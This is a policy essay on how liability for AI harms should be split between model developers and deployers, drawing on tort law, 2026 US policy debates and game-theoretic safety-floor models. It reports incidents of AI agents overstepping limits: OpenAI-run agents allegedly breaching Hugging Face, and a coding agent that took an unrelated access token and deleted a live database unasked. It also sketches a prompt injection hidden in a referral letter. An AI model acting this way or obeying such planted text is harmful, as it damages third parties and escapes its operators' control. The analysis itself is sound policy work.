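If the law made the deployers pay instead, each would build a filter for $20,000 rather than pay $50,000. They would spend less if each gave the developer $2,000 to repair the model, but the repair would also help deployers that gave nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The developer could avoid this problem by charging every customer $2,000 more for a safer model. That only works if customers can tell that the model is safer, which is hard to judge when they see its outputs but not its training.

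The result changes if the repair makes the model less useful. Suppose the hazard is advice about overdoses, and the developer's $2 million repair makes the model refuse to discuss them. Nine hundred of the deployers lose nothing. The other hundred make medical software, and each loses $300,000 because its product can no longer summarise some psychiatric notes. The upstream repair now costs a total of $32 million, and the thousand filters are cheaper. The developer might regain its advantage if it could lift the refusal for medical customers. Calabresi's rule therefore supports placing responsibility on developers most clearly when the model's behaviour is a fault in every setting.

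Nobody has exact figures like these for real models. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a less demanding test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). A court need only decide which party was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of preventing it, and to act on that comparison.

### Training, attackers and money

Calabresi and Hirschoff's test favours holding the developer responsible for anything that depends on training, because only the developer knows what data it used, which kinds of refusal training it tried, and what its tests found before release. The Future of Life Institute adds that victims can't prove carelessness they can't see, and calls the requirement to prove it an impossible burden. This is probably too strong, since American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the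 Curtain*, expect AI companies' records to give plaintiffs a great deal of evidence. Still, a patient with a modest claim probably couldn't afford such a lawsuit.

Some dangers depend very little on where a model is deployed. A hospital's choices affect whether a wrong summary reaches a patient, but they have almost no effect on whether the same model can help someone break into a power company. An attacker can also pick the deployer with the weakest safeguards. If each of a thousand deployers has a safeguard that holds with probability 99.9%, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%. A safeguard in the model protects every product that uses it, but if it fails, it fails in all of them, so the developer should build it well and deployers should still take their own precautions.

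Developers can also usually pay more in damages than deployers can. A software firm worth $5 million that runs a 1% risk of causing a $100 million loss creates an expected loss of $1 million but bears only $50,000 of it, because it can't lose more than it has. It will therefore spend far too little on prevention. Anthropic, by contrast, has paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, as VandeHei and Allen note. That exceeds the Future of Life Institute's threshold for a catastrophic loss, which is $1 billion of property damage. But the institute also warns of losses that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb, and a developer might not be able to absorb them either. And some deployers, such as large banks, could pay for most of the harm they might do.

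### Paying without proof of carelessness

Under negligence law, a developer pays only if the victim proves that it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the best-known academic advocate of applying strict liability to AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI: training and deploying these systems puts outsiders at risk. A shorter summary of his position, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two shortcomings in current American law, namely that victims have to prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits.

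The negligence requirement matters most when nobody knows how to make a model safe. Suppose a developer expects to make $30 million by releasing a model now. It has taken every precaution a court would consider reasonable, yet the model will still do an expected $40 million of harm to outsiders. Under negligence law, the developer owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it has a reason to wait or to look for a precaution that no court would have thought to require.

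Strict liability already applies to activities the law considers abnormally dangerous, meaning they are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, makes a similar case, arguing that nobody can fully remove the risk advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

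These comparisons fit developers imperfectly. The person who sets off the dynamite or keeps the tiger pays damages, not the explosives factory or the breeder. A company that puts a purchased AI agent to work on its network looks rather like the person who sets off the dynamite. Weil himself writes of both training and deploying. The danger of the activity is a reason to make someone pay regardless of how careful they were, but the case for choosing the developer also depends on the arguments about cheap repairs and knowledge of training.

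Some accidents would be too large for anyone to pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes adding punitive damages to the compensation in smaller cases. Suppose there is one $100 billion disaster for every hundred accidents of the same kind that cost $10 million each, and the developer has only $20 billion. The disaster would leave $80 billion unpaid, which a court could cover by adding $800 million to the damages for each smaller accident. However, a court would find it very hard to estimate the ratio of smaller accidents to disasters, and the method fails if the disaster comes first. Weil accepts that liability after the event has limits and considers other policies to fill the gaps. He also suggests that insurance be compulsory and that governments announce the rules before the first suitable case arises.

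Strict liability doesn't require developers to foresee every use of a general-purpose model, which they can fairly say is impossible. A developer needs a rough estimate of its total losses, much as a car insurer does without knowing who will crash, and with thousands of customers it will learn from more accidents than any one customer will. Developers have also foreseen many of the dangers. VandeHei and Allen point out that developers' public warnings could serve as evidence that they knew of the dangers, and expect company lawyers to press for less candour as a result. Strict liability should weaken that pressure, since the developer owes compensation whatever it knew. Punitive damages could restore it if they still depend on whether the company knew of the danger and went ahead anyway.

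### Side effects of a developer-only rule

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability on developers for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and powerful enough to do such harm. It would not cover a wrong drug name in one hospital letter, but it might cover the same fault if 100 patients died from it within a year. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, they would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the whole loss from any of them.

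A developer that releases open weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of models derived from it, for five years after release. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. For example, suppose an open release would bring users $100 million in benefits, cause $20 million of expected harm and earn the developer $5 million. The benefits would exceed the harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose $15 million. A developer that sells access to its model keeps more of the benefit, so it has less reason to withhold the model.

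Supporters can reply that release is the developer's last chance to control an open model, and so the right time to make it consider the risk. The bill's thresholds would also exempt smaller models, which answers the objection for most open models but not for the strongest ones. A US court may also struggle to collect damages from a developer in China. American politicians haven't settled how much these remaining problems matter to them. At the hearing where he called for developer liability, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called for more open-source models made in the United States, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026).

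Kahn also raises the possibility that strict liability will push developers into their customers' markets. A developer that pays for a software firm's mistakes has a reason to want control of the software and the profit from it. The Future of Life Institute's bill could make this worse because it voids contracts in which deployers promise to cover a frontier developer's losses. The developer could still raise its price, but with a single price, careful customers would pay as much as careless ones. If half its customers each cause $1,000 of harm and the other half $9,000, it would have to charge everyone $5,000 to cover the losses.

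The bill's narrow scope is the best reply to this. A developer liable only for catastrophes has little new reason to start selling medical scribes itself. The bill also leaves existing negligence law in place, so victims could still sue a careless deployer. Developers can also set terms of use and suspend customers that break them, at least while they control access to the model. A rule that made developers liable for every ordinary error would be much harder to defend.

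### Washington turns to liability

Developer liability gained support quickly in autumn 2026, partly from officials who preferred it to new regulation. In September David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). On 15 September Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

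Bessent urged Congress not to grant AI companies a liability exemption, which he said they wanted in return for slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a narrower request in an essay that preceded Bessent's testimony. He wanted a waiver, which Constantin describes as an antitrust waiver, so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. FedScoop notes, however, that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

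Bessent and Sacks want to rely on existing law, but Weil thinks it is inadequate. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Weil's warning that an agent might do things for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If he is right, victims would bear some of the losses under existing law. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that companies should be liable but denies that this is an argument against regulation. It is also unclear which company would be liable under existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents and that both the developer and the user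 shape what a model does.

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort and consumer protection laws could already apply to AI companies, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy instead proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking statute and create separate civil and criminal tests for developers and for the operators of agents, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI, and Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains how it treats developers and deployers.

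| Proposal | When the developer is liable | When the deployer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Its frontier model causes catastrophic harm, whatever care it took | Never under the bill, though other law still applies |
| AI LEAD Act | Among other grounds, it designed the system defectively or failed to warn of a danger | It modifies the system without authority or misuses it; it can seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent |
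| Hawley and Murphy's bill | It knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to add reasonable safeguards | It knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |

Of these three, only the institute's bill puts the new liability on developers alone. Hawley and Murphy's is broader in that it includes criminal penalties, but a developer that took reasonable precautions would escape liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill is closer to Weil's position. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Support for "holding developers liable" therefore covers quite different rules.

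On 9 October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It threatened consequences that Eastland describes as unspecified. Kahn thinks the demand was the closest the Trump administration had come to requiring anything of AI developers. Disclosure could make liability more effective, because a victim can't sue until it knows whose agent caused its loss.

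### When the developer runs the agent

In 2026 AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents they were running themselves entered outside organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over one of these incidents, a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. The group alleges that OpenAI disabled its agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. It wants an injunction against unauthorised access and unfair business practices, which its founder hopes will change how the whole industry develops models. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according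 to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general filed a separate suit against OpenAI on 16 November.

Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent called the Hugging Face incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". There was no other obvious party to hold responsible, since OpenAI had trained the models, set the tasks and run the agents. The law group's complaint calls it "both the developer and deployer". The case may help establish that a company is responsible for what its agents do, but it can't settle how a developer and a separate deployer should share a loss.

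The models in the Hugging Face case also differed from those a hospital would normally buy. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but omits or removes them while experimenting. If a bank gave a public model too much access to its network and the model then attacked another company, the bank would have made some of the decisions that OpenAI alone made in the Hugging Face case. VandeHei and Allen expect businesses in the bank's position to face substantial penalties too, and to fight back in court.

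## The case for placing responsibility on deployers

People who want deployers to carry more responsibility think deployers' decisions matter most, because the harm a model does depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what access. A bank, for example, might give an AI agent too much access to its network, a decision in which the model's developer had no part. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models, by contrast, tends to focus on dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

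### Facts the model doesn't have

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that most safety questions can't be answered without a specified context. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and a user can request the email without showing the model that page. A developer could guarantee that its model never writes a phishing email only by making it refuse to write emails.

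A more capable model wouldn't solve this, because the attacker chooses what to tell it. The phisher doesn't need to make the model break its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking those rules and which developers may be able to fix.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to write an urgent email with a link, and ten of them are scammers. If the requests look alike, a model that refuses half of them at random turns away about five scammers and 495 honest users. A scanner that can follow the link has a much better chance of telling the scams from the honest emails. The essay therefore recommends putting most defences against misuse outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output.

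Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones, so a propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary ones about bioengineering, and a model could be guaranteed never to help only if it refused the whole subject.

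They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as well, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They corrected the essay but still thought it worthwhile for a developer to make its model refuse all nudes. This weakens the general claim a little, because it means a developer can sometimes do a lot of good even when the model lacks such facts, provided that a blanket refusal doesn't burden honest users much. Refusing to write any emails would burden them too much, but refusing questions about a narrow area of virology might not, especially as models become more capable and answering a harmful request does more damage. A reply to the essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, concludes that some safety measures belong in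 the model and others in the system or the setting where it runs.

The essay also supports deployer responsibility less directly than its title suggests. In the phishing case, the deployer may be the scammer, and the scanner usually belongs to the recipient's email provider, which is neither developer nor deployer. Narayanan and Kapoor would require whoever hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because an analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has more information than a model processing them one at a time. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, though they see no legal tool to enforce it.

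The essay's argument is mainly about misuse, and the essay says it applies less strongly to accidents. It sets aside the problem of people relying on flawed models for medical advice, where it says studying the model itself makes sense. An AI scribe that drops the word "null" from a test result seems closer to that problem than to phishing. In the comments on AI Snake Oil, one reader complained that the essay doesn't separate the claim that a model's properties aren't enough to ensure safety from the claim that they can't cause a safety problem. The phishing example supports only the first claim.

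### The later case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) presents AI as a tool that people can and should control, and makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. They object that this would restrict firms that are not directly responsible for the harm and deny the tool to the many people who would use it well.

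Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would achieve much, because models with open weights are only months behind the best closed ones. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* similarly calls the safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. For biological threats, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials.

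In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available.

Resilience requires a lot of work from organisations that may have little money or expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk, and that the US government is not good at the coordinated policy that would help them. They count the absence of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience, but somebody still has to pay. A hospital that strengthens its network against attackers using a model it never bought is paying to guard against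 a risk that other people's decisions created. The hospital may be the right party to do that work because it controls the network, but that does not mean it should bear the whole cost.

### Failures that need tools and permissions

The case for placing responsibility on deployers is stronger for agents, because many of their failures can't happen until somebody connects a model to tools and data. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a referral letter telling any AI that reads it to send the patient's record to an outside address. If a hospital's medical-notes product can only draft text, the worst likely result is an odd paragraph that the doctor deletes. If it can also send email, the record may be gone before anyone reads the draft. The model and the letter are the same in both cases, but the software firm and the hospital decided whether the product could send email.

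Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident from late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it without asking anyone. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume containing the live database.

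The agent could not have deleted the data without a token that allowed deletion, and PocketOS was well placed to keep such a token from it. But a more cautious model would have stopped and asked, and Cursor could have required a person to approve anything destructive. PocketOS's permissions were probably the easiest of these three causes to change, because the company didn't need to understand the model to know that a trial system shouldn't be able to delete real customers' data.

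Other industries give operators a similar role. Cloud providers secure their own infrastructure and leave customers to secure what they put on it. In 2011, US bank supervisors told banks to manage the risks of the quantitative models they used, including models bought from vendors. Airlines must manage safety themselves even though other firms build their aircraft. These precedents support giving deployers safety duties and ensuring they have staff competent to carry them out, but they don't support excusing developers, because aircraft makers also have to show that their designs are safe.

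### Regulating the use and the instruction

If harm depends on use, regulators can apply existing rules to each use without deciding which models are dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Safe Models* argues that governance must account for where a system is used, by whom and for what purpose. A medical regulator already knows what a dangerous discharge letter looks like. Rules for models have to rely on cruder measures, such as the amount of computation used in training, and Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers chose the threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather arbitrarily. Regulating by use works less well where no specialist regulator exists, as with a coding agent at a car rental software company.

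In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers part of this gap through its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, describes the agency as "a cop on the beat for our markets". According to PYMNTS, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that it would use its existing powers against harm from AI. He doesn't want it to go further without new instructions from Congress, and MLex's *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* quotes him as saying that it shouldn't "become the general all-purpose AI regulator".

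The FTC's treatment of Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, illustrates the free-market version of this view. In 2024 the agency imposed an order on Rytr because customers could use the tool to write fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* summarises his argument that the law requires proof of substantial injury that consumers can't avoid, and that punishing a developer for what other people might do with a multipurpose tool would discourage innovation. In December 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the FTC set the order aside. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* quotes the agency's warning that the old approach "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Developers are still responsible for their own statements, and the FTC continues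 to pursue companies that make false claims about what their AI products can do (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Speaking about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, reports that Ferguson also claimed that when companies had described systems acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed the systems were following instructions someone had given them. Reuters took Ferguson to mean developers that instruct agents, and within days news outlets reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Hennis observes that the same logic applies to whoever gives the instruction, which is often a deployer's own staff. On that reading, OpenAI would be responsible for the agents it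 set to work before the Hugging Face breach, and a bank would be responsible for the agents it sets to work.

The principle is harder to apply to a mistake that nobody asked for. The software firm requests a summary in its system prompt and the doctor starts the recording, but neither tells the model to drop "null". If whoever gives the instruction is liable for everything that follows, deployers face strict liability, even for faults that came with the model. But if they are liable only for what they requested, nobody is responsible for the missing word.

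Hennis avoids this by dividing the responsibility. The developer answers for the design, its defects and the limits it declared, while the deployer answers for the tasks, the access and the supervision. In his example, a sales team lets an agent merge duplicate customer records, and it merges two that weren't duplicates. The developer is responsible for the merging logic if it was faulty. The team is responsible for giving an untested instruction and for letting the agent change records without review. This division is sensible, but liability no longer simply follows the instruction, and somebody has to work out afterwards whether the logic was faulty.

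### Testing duties in model cards

Developers already assign some safety work to deployers in model cards, the documents they publish with their models. In its card for Llama 4, an open-weight model from April 2025, Meta warns that its testing has not covered, and could not cover, every scenario. It tells firms to test and tune the model for safety in their own applications before deploying them, and to place it inside a larger system with additional safeguards.

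Meta's instruction that deployers test the model is reasonable, since Meta can't run trials on a hospital's wards or see what happens to a model that others download. But being told to test doesn't give a firm the staff or patient records it needs to do so. The model card is more helpful where it gives specific limits. Meta tested the model's understanding of images with up to five at a time and supports twelve languages, and it makes firms responsible for going beyond either limit. Polish isn't one of the twelve, so a software firm that wants to produce discharge letters in Polish at least knows it has to start by testing the model's Polish.

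### What a small firm can do about an inherited fault

Many deployers are small, and critics of this view doubt that such firms can find a fault inherited from the model, let alone repair it. Another reader of AI Snake Oil made an extreme version of this objection, arguing that if every application has its own safety requirements, no ready-made model will meet them, and each firm would need around $100 million to build its own.

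Suppose the software firm tests its product on randomly chosen notes, a clinician needs five minutes to check each one, and the clinician recognises every error. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, the firm would need roughly this much testing:

| How often the fault occurs | Notes to check | Clinician's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 notes | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 notes | 3,000 | 250 hours |
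| 1 in 10,000 notes | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

A small firm could do the work in the first row and perhaps the second, but it would have to repeat that work whenever the developer changed the model. The work in the third row would take a clinician more than a year.

Local knowledge can greatly reduce the number of notes a firm must test to find a fault. Suppose one note in 50 contains "null", and the model drops the word from one in 20 of those, so the fault occurs in one note in 1,000. A firm that thinks to test this word needs only 59 notes containing it for the same 95% chance of finding the fault. A hospital that uses the word every day is more likely than a developer to suggest the test. But someone has to suspect the word first, and the firm has no such clue when an unknown feature of the training data causes the fault.

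Supporters of deployer responsibility can reply that the firm doesn't have to repair the model. It can choose another model, limit what it uses the model for, or decide not to use one. For the medical-notes firm, limiting the use works best. The product could copy test results into the letter word for word and summarise only the rest of the consultation. The letters would be longer and a little less readable, but the firm would have dealt with the "null" error without knowing what caused it. It could make this change even before it found the error, because mistakes in test results are dangerous.

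Switching to another model is less dependable. The firm would have to repeat its tests, and a rival model might drop the same word, particularly if its developer had also trained it to be concise. The firm may also have little time to switch if its current developer is about to retire the old version. If the old version had open weights, the firm could keep it for as long as it liked, but would have to run it or pay a host to do so.

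The hospital can realistically decline, because its doctors can go back to writing their own notes, but a firm that sells only AI scribes would have to close. Neither has a reason to decline over a fault it can't detect. None of the three choices protects anyone from a model that helps attackers, because the attackers will keep using it after the hospital stops.

Deployers can still pressure the developer by leaving. If repairing the model costs $2 million and each customer brings in $30,000 of profit, the developer has a financial reason to make the repair once it expects to lose 67 customers over the fault. Losing one small software firm won't be enough, and unless that firm publishes its test results, the developer's other customers may never learn why it left.

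## The case for binding both, and how one firm's duty changes the other's effort

The arguments for developer responsibility and for deployer responsibility mostly assume that the other firm's effort is fixed. But a developer may test less for dropped words if it knows that the medical software firm has to test for them, and the software firm may skip the test if it trusts the developer. People who want rules for both firms think regulators have to account for these reactions. Their case is almost entirely theoretical, and it starts from an old problem about sharing.

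### Half the reward, half the effort

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied groups whose members work on a joint product and share what it earns. Each member bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of what that effort adds, so each does too little.

Suppose the safety of the medical-notes product is the sum of the developer's effort *a* and the software firm's effort *b*. Each unit of safety brings in 1 in revenue, and the efforts cost *a*² and *b*². If the developer receives a share δ of the revenue, it chooses *a* to maximise

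δ(*a* + *b*) − *a*²

and the answer is *a* = δ/2. The two firms together would earn most if each put in 0.5. With an equal split each puts in 0.25, and their combined profit is 0.375 instead of 0.5. A different split doesn't help, because raising one firm's share lowers the other's. Both would put in 0.5 only if each received the whole revenue. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the condition that rules this out, known as budget balance: the shares have to add up to exactly what the team produced.

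Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider, so that the firms' shares don't always have to add up to the full revenue. For example, the outsider could let the firms divide the revenue if the product's safety reaches 1, and could keep all the revenue if it doesn't. If the developer puts in an effort of 0.5, the software firm earns 0.25 by doing the same and at best nothing by doing less. A regulator that takes unsafe products off the market has a similar effect.

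Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that the scheme doesn't generally work when the members dislike risk, and a small software firm probably wouldn't want to stake a year's revenue on one test result. Better measurement can sometimes replace the outsider. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, members can usually share the proceeds among themselves and still work efficiently if their output has enough measurable dimensions. For two firms that each choose one kind of effort, the paper's formula requires at least three such dimensions.

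Sharing a penalty weakens effort in the same way. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents that two parties can each help to prevent. If the parties spend *x* and *y* on precautions, and an accident that does harm *h* then happens with probability *p*(*x*, *y*), the law should aim to minimise

*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*

A firm that will pay only half the damages minimises its own spending plus half the expected harm. Suppose the expected harm is $300,000, and each firm can reduce it by $100,000 with a precaution that costs $60,000. Both precautions are worth taking. But if the firms split the damages equally, each saves only $50,000 by spending $60,000, so neither takes its precaution.

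Making one party pay for all the harm gives the other less reason to be careful. If Anthropic had to compensate PocketOS in full whenever a coding agent deleted its database, PocketOS would have less reason to keep powerful access tokens away from the agent. Shavell's analysis favours standards of care that apply to both parties. For instance, the injurer could be liable only if the victim took reasonable care. The victim would then be careful so that it could claim compensation, and the injurer would be careful because it would expect to pay.

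When a patient is the victim and both firms could have prevented the harm, a negligence rule can also lead both firms to take precautions. A firm that skipped its precaution while the other firm took its own would owe the whole $200,000 of expected harm, so both firms spend the $60,000. The patient bears the remaining $100,000. This works only if the court knows the right level of care for both firms.

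### A developer, a deployer and a safety floor

A regulator may set a standard for only one of the firms. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) examine how the other firm would respond. Their game closely resembles Holmstrom's problem but adds a regulator and an order of moves. The simplest version, from an earlier paper with the same title (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), deals only with safety.

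The regulator moves first and announces safety floors, the minimum levels that the firms have to reach. The developer's floor, θ₀, applies to the model. The deployer's floor, θ₁, applies to the finished product, so the developer's work counts towards it. The developer then brings the model to safety *a*, and the deployer adds *b*. Either firm can drop out instead, in which case neither earns anything. Otherwise each unit of the product's safety earns *r*, and the payoffs are:

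- developer: δ*r*(*a* + *b*) − *c*₀*a*²
- deployer: (1 − δ)*r*(*a* + *b*) − *c*₁*b*²

The solution starts with the deployer, which moves last. Without a floor, the deployer adds (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁, however safe the model already is. With a floor, it adds that amount or the gap θ₁ − *a*, whichever is larger. It drops out if filling the gap would cost more than its share of the revenue, which happens when the gap exceeds √((1 − δ)*r*θ₁/*c*₁).

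The developer can anticipate all this, so it compares two plans. It can put in δ*r*/2*c*₀, as it would without regulation, or it can do as little as its own floor allows, provided that the remaining gap is small enough for the deployer to fill. It picks the more profitable plan, or drops out if both would lose money.

Now set *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1 and split the revenue equally. The formulas give these results:

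| Floor on developer | Floor on deployer | Developer's effort | Product safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| None | 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The floor of 0.49 on the deployer lets the developer stop work, even though the unregulated product already exceeds that level. If the developer does nothing, the deployer has to bring the product up to 0.49. The developer then loses only 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. Without the floor, the deployer would add only 0.25, and the developer's payoff from doing nothing would drop to 0.125. The floor thus makes the product slightly less safe and takes almost all of the deployer's profit. Laufer and his co-authors call this backfiring.

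In this example, any floor on the deployer between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. The loss is greatest just above 0.375, where safety falls by a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. The harmful range is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. It starts at 0.45 if the developer gets 20%, and at about 0.30 if it gets 80%.

A regulator may require less safety than the market already provides because it doesn't know what the market provides, because products have improved since it wrote the rule, or because it set one floor for many kinds of product. Laufer and colleagues illustrate the last case with a developer that supplies healthcare, law and finance firms. A floor meant to improve the least safe of the three products can be weak for the other two.

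A strong floor on the deployer alone doesn't backfire. At a floor of 1, the developer puts in 0.293, just enough to keep the deployer from dropping out, and the product is as safe as when both firms have floors. Adding a floor of 0.5 for the developer lowers the combined cost of effort from 0.586 to 0.5 and gives the deployer a profit. The profit matters in practice because a firm that expects to earn nothing has little reason to enter the market and will leave if its costs turn out slightly higher than the developer expected. So at high floors, the main reason to bind the developer too is to lower the total cost and change who bears it.

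When the developer moves first, Holmstrom's scheme becomes a strong floor on the deployer. A target for the finished product sets only the firms' combined effort, so the developer can leave most of the work to the deployer. A separate floor for the developer prevents this.

A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this game, because the deployer adds its 0.25 on top of whatever it receives. With a floor of 0.5, product safety rises to 0.75. The developer pays for the improvement and the deployer gets most of the benefit, so the developer has good reason to oppose such a rule.

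A token duty on the developer isn't enough to prevent backfiring, though. If the deployer's floor is 0.49 and the developer's is 0.2, the developer cuts its effort from 0.25 to 0.2, and the product still ends up at 0.49. To keep the developer from cutting back, its floor has to be about 0.24, almost the effort it would have made anyway.

### Why the firms can't just promise

Both firms earn more with floors of 0.5 and 1 than without regulation, so one might expect them to agree on these floors themselves.

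Suppose the firms agree to put in 0.5 each, and the developer keeps its promise. The deployer now earns 0.25 if it also puts in 0.5, but 0.3125 if it puts in only 0.25. It therefore breaks its promise, leaving the developer with 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. The developer can predict this, so it puts in only 0.25, and the outcome is the same as with no agreement. A regulatory floor makes the deployer's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms publicly ask for regulation.

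Changing the revenue split doesn't solve the problem either. In the 2025 paper, the firms bargain over the split after they learn of the 0.49 floor and choose the split that maximizes their combined payoff. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue and puts in 0.245, so it hardly reduces its effort. But the product still ends up at the 0.49 floor, and the deployer's payoff falls to zero.

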